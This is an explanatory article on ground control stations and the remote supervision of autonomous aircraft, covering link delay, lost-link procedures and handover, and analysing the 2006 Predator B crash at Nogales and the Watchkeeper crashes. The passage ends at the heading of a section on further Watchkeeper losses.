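# Ground control stations and remote supervision of autonomous aircraft

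## Remote pilots, ground stations and flight recorders

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board. People on the ground fly it, direct it or only monitor it from a ground control station, which consists of the consoles, displays and software they use to do so. The station may be a hand-held controller, a laptop, a trailer full of screens or a room in an office building, and it may be beside the runway or on another continent. Engineers flew the first radio-controlled aircraft during the First World War, and armed forces were the main users for most of the century that followed. Civil operators now use uncrewed aircraft to inspect pipelines, fight fires and deliver parcels, and several companies are trying to carry freight and passengers.

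As software takes over more of the flying, the person at the ground station goes from being a remote pilot to being a remote supervisor. A remote pilot is responsible for the flight and can change its course from the ground. A remote supervisor monitors one or more aircraft that fly themselves and steps in only when something goes wrong.

A remote supervisor may make a flight safer, or may mainly serve as someone to blame when it goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Deciding whether that has happened in a given crash takes evidence, so it matters whether the recorders and logs can show if a person, a design or a piece of software failed.

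Accident rates give some reason to worry about controlling aircraft from the ground. In *The Human Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a NASA presentation from about 2016, Hobbs and Null put the US Army's accident rate at 49 per 100,000 flight hours for uncrewed aircraft and 4 for crewed ones. The US Air Force was losing its large MQ-9 drones at ten times the rate of its crewed aircraft. These figures are a decade old, and they do not show that ground stations were the cause, since armed forces build drones more cheaply and risk them more freely than aircraft with people inside. But the drones did have crews on the ground, and that was evidently not enough to bring their accident rates down to those of crewed aircraft.

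### What passes over the command link

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, treats the aircraft, the ground control station and the command link between them as one system. ICAO's *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (2015) equates this radio link with the wires that run from a cockpit to the control surfaces.

The uplink carries the pilot's commands, which may be stick and throttle signals or headings, altitudes, speeds and waypoints (map positions the aircraft is to fly through). It can also carry radio frequencies, transponder codes and, on long flights, updated weather and revised flight plans. The downlink carries position, attitude, engine and fuel readings, traffic and terrain warnings, and the condition of the link itself. Voice calls to air traffic control often use the same link, and the aircraft relays them.

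A remote pilot gets no sensation from the aircraft unless the downlink carries it. Hobbs and Null collected reports of 90 incidents from 23 remote pilots in small focus groups, enough to show what can happen but not how often. One pilot had commanded an aircraft to level off at 5,000 feet and could not tell whether it was still climbing until the display showed it 300 feet too high. Someone on board would have felt whether it leveled off.

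### Why delay favours automation

Suppose the station and the aircraft are out of direct radio range and communicate through a geostationary satellite, which hangs over one point on the equator at a height of about 35,786 km. The pilot moves the stick. The command travels up to the satellite and down to the aircraft. The aircraft banks, and the reading of its new bank angle travels up to the satellite and down to the pilot's display. That makes four legs, at the speed of light:

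4 × 35,786 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 0.48 seconds

This minimum assumes that the satellite is directly overhead at both ends. Near the edge of the satellite's coverage, each leg is closer to 41,700 km and the total is 0.56 seconds. Some networks route everything through a central gateway on the ground. If no cable joins the gateway to the station, the signal has to travel up to the satellite and back down twice in each direction, which takes about 0.95 seconds. Processing adds further delay. Hobbs and Shively, in *Human Factor Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, give control-link delays of hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds.

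A delay of half a second can make a remote pilot worsen the motion they are trying to correct. Suppose a gust has set an aircraft rocking from side to side once every two seconds. The pilot sees the left wing at its lowest and corrects to the right, but the picture is already 0.24 seconds old and the correction takes another 0.24 seconds to arrive. By then the aircraft has gone through almost a quarter of its cycle, and the wings are passing through level and rolling right by themselves. The correction pushes them further past level, and stronger corrections make the rocking worse.

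The remedy is to put the fast part of the job on the aircraft. An autopilot on board reads the sensors and moves the control surfaces many times a second with no satellite in between, and the pilot sends up only a target, such as a heading or an altitude. A target that arrives half a second late does little damage. Hobbs and Shively accordingly describe delay as most troublesome under direct manual control and less so under automation. So over a geostationary link hand-flying gives way to software even if the software is fairly crude. (Low-orbit satellites, at around 550 km, cut the four legs to under a hundredth of a second, though they do nothing about the processing.)

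Automation does not help remote pilots with radio conversation. A pilot in the study by Hobbs and Null described listening for a gap on a busy frequency and pressing the talk button, but the satellite delay used up the gap and the call went out on top of someone else's.

### Lost link

A lost link is a break in the command link, after which the aircraft follows instructions stored in advance. ICAO defines it by the pilot's ability to act, so a link can count as lost even if some data is still getting through. Commands may be delayed up to a set number of seconds, which varies with the type of control, the phase of flight and the airspace, and beyond that limit the link is considered lost. If the limit is too short, every brief interruption triggers the procedure, and if it is too long, the aircraft keeps flying among other traffic with nobody in command. One pilot's aircraft kept turning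 back when the signal dropped and resuming its mission when the signal returned, which burned fuel. The pilot then set the timer to just under the length of the whole mission, which removed nearly all of the protection.

The link can break because of hills, weather, jamming, equipment failure at either end, a wrong switch setting, or the aircraft's own body blocking the signal in a steep turn. Another pilot lost the link for a second when the aircraft, about 90 km from the antenna, passed behind a mountain peak, and the aircraft went into its emergency mode. Backup links help, especially if one uses satellites and the other uses ground radio. ICAO still expects occasional losses and asks for designs in which a loss does not lead to a catastrophe.

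ICAO lists five things that the aircraft might do next:

- carry on with the original flight plan, possibly for hours and across borders;
- land at the nearest suitable site that has agreed to take it;
- return to where it took off;
- end the flight deliberately, at some risk to whoever is underneath;
- climb in search of a signal, at some risk to whoever is above.

It prefers the nearest suitable site for most operations, because that keeps the time without a commander short.

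Whichever option the operator chooses, it can become unsafe if the crew does not update it during the flight. In one incident from the focus groups, the crew had stored a lost-link route that was valid at take-off, but nobody revised it as the flight went on. By the time anyone noticed, the route to the next waypoint passed through terrain. The omission might have been hours old. The link did not fail, but if it had, the aircraft would have crashed while no one could control it.

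### Handover

The next shift noticed the bad route while taking over. Handover is the transfer of control of an aircraft in flight from one console, station or crew to another. ICAO reserves the word for transfers between stations and treats a change of pilot at the same console as an ordinary relief. Long flights may need several handovers. An operator may also control the landing from a station near the runway, where the radio path is short, and the cruise from a distant one.

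ICAO's handover procedure begins with the two pilots talking, preferably over a line that does not run through the aircraft. They check that the receiving station is ready and that its software and link settings match the aircraft. The outgoing pilot briefs the incoming one on position, faults, fuel, link configuration and any limits on performance, and the incoming pilot accepts control only when satisfied with all of it.

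When control of an aircraft passes from one ground station to another, the settings on the receiving console become commands. In one pre-flight check that a pilot described to Hobbs and Null, the first station had the engine at idle and the parking brake on, while the second had the brake off and power at 80 per cent. When control switched, the engine revved up and the aircraft jumped its chocks. Another pilot, preparing for a transfer, accidentally left the station's transmitters on and took control of the aircraft earlier than intended by turning the antenna to pick up its data.

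### From the stick to no means of intervening

For flights beyond the pilot's sight, ICAO sorts control into three categories. Direct control gives the pilot the equivalent of stick, pedals and throttle. Autopilot control lets the pilot set only heading, altitude and speed. Waypoint control lets the pilot change only the route, by adding or deleting points. Each step places lower demands on the control link but leaves the pilot less able to respond. When a controller orders a turn to a particular heading, a pilot with waypoint control has to estimate where a new point would produce roughly that track, and type it in. ICAO expected this limitation to keep such aircraft out of busy airspace.

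Under supervision by exception, a further step towards autonomy, the aircraft flies the route and deals with traffic and terrain by itself, and the person acts only when there is an alarm or a doubt. ICAO's guidance on automatic terrain avoidance already follows this pattern. The aircraft manoeuvres by default, and the pilot can abort the manoeuvre in the rare case where there is reason to think it more dangerous than doing nothing. Hobbs and Shively point out that this is difficult for the human, who has to stay engaged through long periods of very little work and then cope with a sudden surge. Experiments are needed to find how many aircraft one person can supervise this way, and NASA, Wing and Wisk have run some.

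ICAO calls an aircraft autonomous only if it "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". A remotely piloted aircraft can complete a whole trip without pilot intervention and still be remotely piloted; ICAO calls such a trip an autonomous operation. Sophistication doesn't matter, so a free balloon is autonomous, but an aircraft that plans its own route and lands itself is not if someone on the ground can overrule it. Companies use the word much more loosely. A *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel (RPASP) Working Paper*, written for ICAO's specialists in 2017, noted the confusion and proposed describing automation task by task.

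The definition is also hard to reconcile with lost link, during which the pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft cannot intervene either. Some designs also deliberately prevent intervention. ICAO's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS) Concept of Operations for International IFR Operations* (2017) requires that remote pilots be able to override automated functions, except where there is no time (an imminent collision, for example) or where the task is too complex for intervention to be reasonable. It also requires that responsibility and liability stay with the operator and its flight crew. The operator is usually a company, so the burden need not fall on the individual pilot. Still, the crew remains answerable even when the design may prevent them from intervening, which is the situation Elish's term describes.

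### Civil autonomous flight in late 2026

In September 2026 an aircraft crossed the United States autonomously for the first time. The aircraft, a single-engined Cessna Caravan utility aeroplane that the air-taxi company Joby Aviation had converted, left Concord, California, on 8 September. *Joby completes autonomous coast-to-coast US flight* (Browning, 2026) reported its arrival on North Carolina's Outer Banks on 16 September. According to Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026), it covered 3,199 miles, with stops that included Phoenix and Fort Worth, and taxied, took off, navigated and landed by itself. It also rerouted around thunderstorms. Supervisors in California and at an air base in South Carolina watched from as far as 2,323 miles away.

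A safety pilot was on board throughout the crossing and made no control inputs. This is strong evidence about normal operation but weaker evidence about the remote supervisor, because it doesn't show how much the people on the ground did, and the safety pilot was available for any failure they could not handle. In ICAO's terms, the crossing was at most an autonomous operation.

Wisk Aero, a Boeing subsidiary, has developed an electric air taxi, the Generation 6, that takes off vertically. It has no cockpit, and so no place for a spare pilot. Australian Flying's *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2026) reported in January that the aircraft had made its first flight at Hollister, California, with a take-off, hover and some stabilised manoeuvres, and that Wisk had applied to the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, to certify it. Wisk intends a supervisor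 on the ground to oversee several of these aircraft at once while they carry passengers. ICAO's 2017 concept left out both carrying people and having one pilot control several aircraft. According to the timetable in Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*, the first international operating standards for remotely piloted aircraft became applicable only on 26 November 2026.

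### What an investigator may find

When an uncrewed aircraft crashes, the evidence may be split between the wreck and one or more ground stations. Much of it may be on ordinary computer memory rather than in the two armoured flight recorders that investigators look for in an airliner's wreckage.

| Record | What it holds | What it can survive by design |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder, on the aircraft | A fixed list of measurements, such as speed, altitude and control positions | On airliners, typically an impact of 3,400 g, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C and deep-sea pressure |
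| Cockpit voice recorder | Crew speech, radio calls and background sound | The same as the flight data recorder, if it is on the aircraft; with an uncrewed aircraft the voices are at the station |
| Telemetry, saved on the ground | Whatever the downlink delivered | The crash itself, since the copy is already elsewhere; it stops when the link stops |
| Ground station log | Commands sent, console settings, alarms | Normal indoor use; the dangers are overwriting, restarts and disk failure |
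| Memory card in the aircraft | The flight log, a file that the aircraft's own software writes | Everyday handling and vibration, with no crash or fire rating; the last moments may be missing if power fails before the software saves them |

Small drones often carry only a memory card. For larger aircraft, ICAO suggests that it may be necessary to record everything both on board and at the ground station, so that investigators still have the data if the link is lost. This takes more bandwidth and storage, and on a very long flight the onboard recorder can fill up and overwrite earlier data unless the aircraft transmits it to the ground first. ICAO also wants operators to define what they will record during a handover, so that investigators can reconstruct who had control. If the ground station is in a different country from the wreck, investigators need help from the station's country to get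 the evidence held there.

The ground station's log and the aircraft's log both matter for attribution, which means tracing an accident to a particular person, component, design decision or organisation. For example, an aircraft might turn left when it should have flown straight. If the station's log contains a command to turn and the aircraft's log records its arrival, the turn came from the ground, but if neither log contains a command, the turn began on board. An investigator who has only the telemetry, which may record nothing but the turn, cannot tell these cases apart.

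Even complete logs may not show whether a person failed. ICAO recognises that an undetected fault can make a station send erroneous messages to the aircraft, and that the lost-link procedure gives no protection against them. In a log, such a message could look just like a pilot's command. Real key presses can also mislead. One pilot told Hobbs and Null about an operator who put a manual down on the keyboard. The manual's weight, and then further pressure on the space bar as the operator handled it, stepped through the menus and armed the command that destroys the aircraft. The operator saw the countdown in time and cancelled it. Otherwise, the station's log could have contained a série of valid key presses from the right console, ending with the command to destroy the aircraft.

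## The Predator B crash at Nogales in 2006: a console that invited the error

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, was watching the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Its engine stopped, and it glided into a hillside near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The remote pilot had moved control from one console to the one beside it, where a lever was set for the camera. After the switch, the lever's position shut off the fuel at about 15,000 feet. A similar mismatch between two stations made an aircraft jump its chocks in the pre-flight check that a pilot described to Hobbs and Null.

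The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, had never before investigated the crash of an uncrewed aircraft. Data from the ground control station let its investigators time the aircraft's movements to the second. They had no recording of the crew inside the station, so they had to rely on interviews to learn what the crew had said and believed.

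### The night of the accident

General Atomics, the manufacturer, had a contract to maintain the aircraft and fly it from a ground control station at Libby Army Airfield in Sierra Vista. The station had two nearly identical consoles side by side. The pilot normally sat at one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other.

Take-off was due at 17:00. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), a technician could not get a command link from the pilot's console, and restarting both consoles did not help. Support staff in California suggested swapping the main processor cards between the pilot's console and the backup, which would move any faulty card in the pilot's console to the backup. Both consoles connected after the swap, and the aircraft left at 18:51.

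The accident pilot began his second shift at 03:00. Some time later, the lower screen at his console went blank, and when it came back, the data on it had frozen. He told the agent that he needed the other seat, and the agent left the station. He also phoned his instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp.

The checklist for a frozen console called for a pilot in each seat and five checks on the console about to take over: stability augmentation on, ignition on, and the fuel, speed and power levers matched to those on the old console. The pilot did not use the checklist. He remembered making the first two checks, but told investigators he had been in a "hurry" and had not matched the levers.

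| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the camera console |
| 03:32:58 | The fuel lever on that console is in the "stop" position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on the lower display |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture is lost |
| 03:33:48 | A speed warning appears; the nose pitches up, then down |
| 03:34:11 | The aircraft enters a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | All telemetry and video stop |
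| 03:39:45 | A controller tells the pilot that radar contact is lost |
| 03:40 | The pilot reports a lost link |
| 03:49 | Recorded radar data contain a last reflection, at the crash site |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits the ground |

### From engine failure to lost link

Without the engine, the aircraft had only battery power and began switching off equipment to save it. It shut down the transponder, which gives air traffic controllers an aircraft's identity and altitude, and the satellite link, which was the backup route for commands. The automatic ignition system worked only if the satellite equipment was running, so the shutdown also disabled one of the means of restarting the engine.

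The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The crew decided to switch off the ground data terminal, the station's radio link to the aircraft, so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure. The pilot expected it to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a stored route until someone regained contact. The technician cut the power to the terminal, probably at 03:35:03, when the telemetry ended.

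This was a reasonable response to a frozen console, but it left nobody on the ground able to reopen the fuel valve, and the onboard software could not reopen it by itself. Without its engine, the aircraft could not climb. The instructor arrived shortly afterwards, looked at the console and said that the controls were in the wrong positions. He tried to reconnect from there and from a smaller mobile station nearby, but the aircraft had already sunk below the antennas' line of sight.

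It did not have far to sink. That month the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had raised the aircraft's operating altitude from 13,000 to 15,000 feet to keep it in radio contact. The crash site was at 3,803 feet, and the glide lasted about 17 minutes, which gives an average descent of

(15,000 − 3,803) ÷ 17 ≈ 660 feet per minute

At that rate the aircraft was back at 13,000 feet about three minutes after the engine stopped. For the first two of those minutes, the crew could still have sent the right command from the console they were using.

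The lost-link instructions were out of date as well. The pilot who set up the mission had entered an altitude of 9,000 feet, and nobody increased it as the aircraft moved away from the airfield. Even with a working engine, the aircraft would have descended below its reserved airspace, which began at 14,000 feet.

Controllers did not know where the aircraft was going. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the FAA found that CBP routinely changed the lost-link route without telling them. The aircraft had flown itself home on earlier occasions, so the supervisor expected a call in about 45 minutes to say it had landed. The controllers responsible for the airspace did not know its position for nearly three hours. Their centre filed no accident report, because its manager did not think a crash counted as an aircraft accident if nobody had boarded the aircraft.

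### One lever for the camera and the fuel

The lever that stopped the engine is called the condition lever. At the console controlling the aircraft, the forward third of its travel lets fuel flow, the middle third closes the fuel valve, and the rear third also feathers the propeller, turning the blades edge-on to the wind. At the camera console, moving the same lever forward opens the camera's iris, moving it back closes the iris, and the middle position locks the iris.

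Camera operators typically left the lever in the middle, a position that cut off the fuel when their console was controlling the aircraft. Transferring control to that console would therefore stop the engine unless someone moved the lever first.

The station had no interlock, a mechanism that would have blocked the handover until the levers on the two consoles matched. The only safeguard was the checklist, which depended on someone reading it just after a screen had frozen.

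A similar shutdown had happened in July 2004, when the crew of an Altair, a very similar General Atomics aircraft that the US Coast Guard was operating, switched positions and cut off the fuel. That crew restarted the engine. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to CBP cites the incident as evidence that giving one lever two functions can cause an unintended shutdown. General Atomics had 21 months between the two events to separate the functions or add an interlock.

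### A warning that could have meant anything

The system detected the engine failure within four seconds of the handover and sounded an alarm, but it used the same tone for every fault. The technician thought the alarm meant that the satellite link had been lost.

The pilot's console normally showed the engine readings on its upper display and turned them red when something was wrong. The camera console did not usually show them, because a camera operator does not need them, and the pilot said they were missing after the switch. The warning did appear on the lower display, but several other warnings were also highlighted there and nothing marked the most urgent. In a crewed aircraft, the pilot would probably have heard the engine wind down.

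With so little information, the pilot could not easily tell whether the second console had frozen too. The technician remembered him saying that it had, but the telemetry contradicts this. The NTSB found that the console was working and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. The weak warning probably deprived the crew of their chance to save the aircraft, although it did not cause the engine to stop.

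### Sixteen lock-ups

The switch would not have been necessary if the pilot's console had kept working. A log in the station listed 16 lock-ups between 12 December 2005 and the accident, at both consoles, with no data to explain them. The NTSB's letters count nine in the three months before the accident, including two before take-off that day. The periods differ, so both counts may be right.

CBP and General Atomics had come to treat lock-ups as routine and cleared them by switching the power off and on. The maintenance log listed no repair after a lock-up six days before the crash. Werfelman (2007), in *Reining in the UAs*, reported that the technician swapped the processor cards on the night of the accident because spare parts were scarce. Investigators tried to reproduce the fault in May 2006 and failed.

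A small chance of human error becomes serious if the occasion for it comes up often enough. Sixteen lock-ups in 134 days is a rate of about 44 a year. Suppose that each one led to a handover in flight, and that pilots forgot the lever only once in a hundred handovers. The chance of at least one engine shutdown in a year would be

1 − 0.99⁴⁴ ≈ 0.36

The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and the true number of handovers was lower because some lock-ups happened on the ground. But even careful pilots would eventually have stopped an engine.

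### A pilot without full approval

The accident pilot had 3,571 flight hours, including 519 on the Predator A, an earlier and simpler model whose console had no condition lever to match. He had only 27 hours on the Predator B, five of them in training. No simulator existed for it, so he could have rehearsed a frozen console only in a real aircraft. His training form listed five events as not done, two of them on handover procedures, and his records showed no specific training in switching between consoles.

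An Air Force representative normally had to approve a pilot's training before CBP decided whether to accept the pilot. General Atomics asked CBP to add this pilot to its list before that approval came. A CBP employee still training for the approval job agreed verbally, on the condition that an instructor be physically present in the station. On the night of the accident, the instructor was in the hangar. Ten days after the crash, the Air Force representative turned the pilot down because of the missing training.

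The flight was a government operation, so CBP, rather than an outside regulator, was responsible for overseeing its safety. CBP could not certify that the aircraft was airworthy, and the FAA had temporarily waived that requirement, partly for reasons of national security.

### Pilot error or design error

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cited the pilot's failure to use the checklist, which led to the fuel cut-off, and the instructor's absence. It listed the unresolved lock-ups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and CBP's inadequate surveillance of the programme as contributing factors. The statement does not mention the lever's double function, the missing interlock or the warnings. FlightGlobal had already reported, from the NTSB's preliminary information, that "operator error" caused the crash.

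*Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reanalysed the accident using a scheme that sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. Under this scheme, the skipped checklist, the agent's departure and the technician's failure to act as co-pilot are unsafe acts. The lever, the lock-ups and the automatic ignition system are preconditions. The missing simulator and the muddled approval of pilots are organisational influences.

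They describe the pilot's mistake as mode confusion, in which a person overlooks the state a system is in and is surprised by how it behaves. They would have fitted a warning and a lockout for mismatched levers. They doubt that more training is the answer, because people will still make mistakes.

The NTSB's order of causes has some merit. The checklist was at the console and would have worked. The autopilot had been holding altitude, speed and heading, so the frozen screen did not obviously leave the pilot with only seconds to act. However, the NTSB's brief gives no time for the freeze, so it is hard to judge how much reason he had to hurry. The instructor recognised the wrong lever positions almost immediately, which suggests that a properly supervised pilot might have saved the aircraft.

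Still, the facts support Carrigan and colleagues better. A different crew had already stopped an engine in the same way in 2004, which is hard to explain by one pilot's carelessness. An interlock or a separate camera lever would have prevented the shutdown whether or not the pilot read the checklist. Better training would only have made the mistake rarer. The NTSB's documents do not give the number of handovers that went smoothly, which would help show how error-prone the design was.

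Carrigan and colleagues overstate how much the NTSB missed, though. They present complacency and the lack of a system reliability analysis as findings that the NTSB's report did not directly produce. But in its letter to CBP, the NTSB objected that CBP and General Atomics accepted lock-ups as routine, and that CBP never required General Atomics to do a comprehensive safety assessment of the system. It also plainly criticised the lever. The two accounts differ mostly in what they put first, which matters because someone who read only the probable cause would not learn that the lever had two functions. The pilot did have control of the lever, so he is not a pure case of Elish's moral crumple zone, but the official summary puts more of the blame on him than the NTSB's own evidence supports.

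Carrigan and colleagues also treat the automatic ignition system as a single point of failure, because it depended on satellite equipment that shut down when the engine did. They are right, but keeping that equipment powered would not have been enough. An automatic restart also required the condition lever to be in its forward range, so someone still had to notice where the lever was. The camera console's satellite control function had also been out of order since before the flight.

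### The recommendations and what followed

The NTSB issued 22 recommendations, 17 to CBP and five to the FAA. It asked CBP to have General Atomics modify the system so that inadvertent engine shutdowns do not occur, without specifying how. It also wanted:

- distinct warnings for engine failure and console lock-ups, in order of urgency;
- the causes of the lock-ups found and corrected;
- a transponder that keeps working after an engine failure;
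- a way to restart the engine during a lost link that does not depend on line of sight;
- pilots proficient in emergency procedures, with a backup pilot or equivalent readily available.

The NTSB asked both CBP and the FAA to require recordings of all conversations between remote pilots, controllers and support staff, including telephone calls. At Nogales the radio calls to controllers were recorded, but once the search began people used the telephone, and nobody recorded those calls or the conversations inside the station. This left an incomplete account of the decision that contributed most to the crash, which was to shut down the ground data terminal. The pilot said he made that decision, while the technician said he told the pilot they needed to do it. A voice recording could have settled who proposed the shutdown and whether either of them had considered the engine.

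By October 2007 CBP had reviewed its programme and introduced new policies, procedures and training, which the NTSB welcomed. The FAA told the NTSB that it now required operators to report irregularities such as lock-ups. The most direct remedy for the accident was a proposed interlock that would block a handover if the lever positions did not match. The NTSB could not judge whether it worked, because CBP and General Atomics had not released the design details.

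Consoles were still locking up in November 2006, when one froze during an experimental flight of another CBP Predator B. The pilot ordered the aircraft home. During the landing, a fault changed the camera view, and the pilot steered the aircraft off the side of the runway.

Werfelman quotes NTSB chairman Mark Rosenker on the lesson for training: "The pilot is still the pilot", whether at a remote console or on a flight deck. This is a good reason to train remote pilots properly, and an equally good one to give them controls that would be acceptable on a flight deck.

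### What NASA's guidance would have changed

NASA researchers later worked on human factors guidelines for ground control stations. Hobbs and Shively argue that designers should not wait for accidents to reveal faults, as they often did in the early decades of crewed flight. Their guidelines are voluntary and mostly state what a station should achieve, leaving the designer to decide how, because detailed rules could settle the design of a young technology too early.

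The items closest to the Nogales faults are in *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (Shively, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015), a paper that lists issues for ICAO's specialist panel to consider, some as firm advice and others as open questions.

| Fault at Nogales | Relevant guidance | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| One lever for camera and fuel | Keep payload controls separate and distinct from flight controls (Shively and colleagues) | Removes the cause of the shutdown |
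| No interlock | Make settings consistent before a handover; include design features that support transfers (Shively and colleagues) | Removes the fault only if the designer chooses an interlock; a checklist already existed |
| Weak engine warning | Put information in order of priority and reduce clutter (Hobbs and Shively) | Makes a restart more likely |
| Repeated lock-ups | Apply suitable reliability requirements to the station's hardware and software (Shively and colleagues) | Removes the reason for the handover, if the standard is strict enough |
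| Satellite link lost with the engine | Ensure that engine failure and its electrical effects do not impair the command link (Shively and colleagues) | Keeps a backup route open, provided that the console can use it |

The advice on separate controls is the simplest of these and would have helped the most. Shively and colleagues say that shared controls had led to "significant design-induced errors" in several existing stations, so the problem extended beyond Nogales and still existed nine years later. They also say that crews at the time sometimes diagnosed and corrected console lock-ups during flight.

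They also want the pilot to have access to all critical controls if the main console fails, but a backup that starts with the wrong settings can be more dangerous than the original fault. The Nogales station technically met their requirement, since the second console had every control needed to keep the engine running. The aircraft kept flying after the first console's display froze, but its engine stopped when control passed to the second console, which had the wrong settings.

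Hobbs and Shively also recommend human failure modes and effects analysis, a design process that might have exposed this in advance. The analyst goes through a task step by step, asks how a person might get each step wrong, and traces the consequences. At the third step of the Nogales checklist, the analyst would have found that the engine stops if the pilot forgets to match the fuel lever, and could have asked for an interlock before anyone flew the aircraft.

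Shively and colleagues suggest using ground-based recorders instead of or alongside onboard ones, because nobody may bother to recover an uncrewed aircraft that crashes in a remote place. The Nogales station already recorded its telemetry on the ground, so investigators knew the lever's position one second after the handover. The proposal covers data and would not by itself have captured the conversation in the station, so the NTSB went further in recommending voice recording.

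ASTM also has a project to turn such advice into an industry standard. *New Practice for UAS Ground Control System Human Factors* is meant to define minimum requirements for stations whose crews control automated aircraft beyond visual line of sight. It leaves the additional requirements for controlling several aircraft at once to other documents.

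## Watchkeeper losses: what happened when operators stepped in

The British Army's Watchkeeper depends less on its crew than the aircraft at Nogales, where the pilot left out a necessary step. Onboard software controls takeoff, flight along the route and landing, and the crew can override parts of it. Five of the 54 aircraft that the Ministry of Defence ordered crashed between October 2014 and June 2018. A command from the crew contributed to three of these crashes. The other two aircraft fell into the sea, and there is less evidence about what their crews could have done.

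### How a Watchkeeper lands

The Watchkeeper is a surveillance aircraft with a wingspan of about 11 metres and a maximum weight of 500 kg. Thales UK leads the programme, and the Israeli company Elbit Systems supplies the aircraft. The ground control station is a 20-foot container where a pilot commands the aircraft, a payload operator works the cameras and radar, and a captain sits behind them.

According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the onboard computer has full authority over the control surfaces, and the crew can only send it commands. A pilot who is unhappy with how a landing looks therefore cannot steer slightly left or add a little power. A few urgent commands have their own keys, including one that aborts a landing and one that cuts the engine.

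The inquiry described the landing sequence as it stood in 2015:

1. At the "connect point", the last waypoint of the route home, the aircraft lowers its flaps, slows to about 55 knots and switches on two laser altimeters, which measure the distance to whatever is underneath.
2. It descends towards the runway at an angle of 3 degrees.
3. At a height of 7 metres it halves that angle and lines up its nose with the runway.
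4. At 1 metre the software opens a short time window in which it can register a touchdown.
5. After registering one, it pushes the nose down so that the nose wheel can steer, and idles the engine. A hook then catches a cable across the runway, because the aircraft has no brakes.

If the aircraft has not reached the rolling stage within 2.8 seconds of the start of that window, the software aborts the landing. The aircraft applies take-off power and climbs to a go-around point, and the station displays the reason for the abort.

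The software infers a touchdown from the aircraft's motion. It takes a measure of vertical acceleration, in metres per second squared, and subtracts the rate at which the nose is rising, in degrees per second. If the result stays above 7 for a tenth of a second, the software registers a touchdown. A normal landing gives a high value because the wheels jolt the aircraft upwards while the nose drops.

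Elbit's earlier Hermes 450 had a mechanical switch on the main landing gear instead. Thales told the inquiry that some of those switches had failed, and that rough airstrips would make damage more likely. The Watchkeeper has a switch on its nose wheel that keeps the radar and the high-powered laser from operating on the ground, but the landing software does not use it.

With this method, the software can register a touchdown in mid-air and push the nose down too early, or miss a real touchdown and make the aircraft take off again. Watchkeepers have crashed after both errors.

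### WK050: an engine cut during a go-around

On 13 June 2018 WK050 came in to land at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth, during a test. The BBC's *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals* quotes the Ministry of Defence's account. The aircraft touched down beyond the planned point and veered to the right, and its computer did not register the landing. As it approached the end of the runway, it automatically aborted the landing, powered up its engine and climbed. The pilot cut the engine at 40 feet, and the aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point. The crash site was less than a mile from a school that was holding a sports day.

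The ministry's report concluded that pressing the engine cut caused the accident. If the crew had done nothing, the aircraft "would have completed its automatic go-around", and the crew could then have commanded another approach.

That prediction is credible because WK050 was already climbing. Another Watchkeeper, WK006, had made a fully automatic go-around about eight minutes before it crashed in 2015, although it started from more than 300 feet up, not from the runway. WK050's next approach might have failed too, since whatever stopped the computer from registering the first landing could have done so again. But waiting would have given the crew time to work out what was wrong.

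The pilot's reasons are harder to establish, and the BBC's account gives none. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the report after a freedom of information request, but first removed personal information, technical details that it said would harm a contractor, and material it thought likely to damage relations with allies.

The pilot may have taken the go-around for a loss of control. The aircraft had landed late, swerved and kept going, and then its engine powered up near the end of the runway. There was not much time to think, either. At 55 knots, or 28.3 metres per second, an aircraft covers the distance from the landing point to the tree in about

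900 ÷ 28.3 ≈ 32 seconds

The real figure was probably somewhat longer, because the aircraft would have slowed on the ground, but the climb to 40 feet took up only part of it. Cutting the engine might have been right a few seconds earlier, while the wheels were still on the runway, but at 40 feet it left the aircraft unable to stay airborne.

It is also unclear why the computer did not register the landing. A soft touchdown might not have reached the threshold of 7. The 2015 time limit does not fit the accident well, though, because an aircraft at that speed covers only about 80 metres in 2.8 seconds. Either WK050 touched down close to the end of the runway, something else triggered the abort, or the software had changed.

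The ministry's statement of cause is correct but incomplete. The aircraft would not have crashed without the engine cut, but if the computer had registered the landing, the aircraft would not have taken off again and the pilot would have had no climb to interrupt. The WK006 inquiry defined a causal factor as anything that led directly to the accident, alone or in combination, and a contributory factor as anything that made it more likely. By those definitions, the missed touchdown should be listed with the engine cut. The ministry evidently looked beyond the pilot, because Thales told the BBC that it had already addressed most of the report's recommendations. But the ministry's stated cause, like the official one for Nogales, still puts the pilot's mistake ahead of the fault that led to it.

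### WK006 and WK031: overrides that removed a protection

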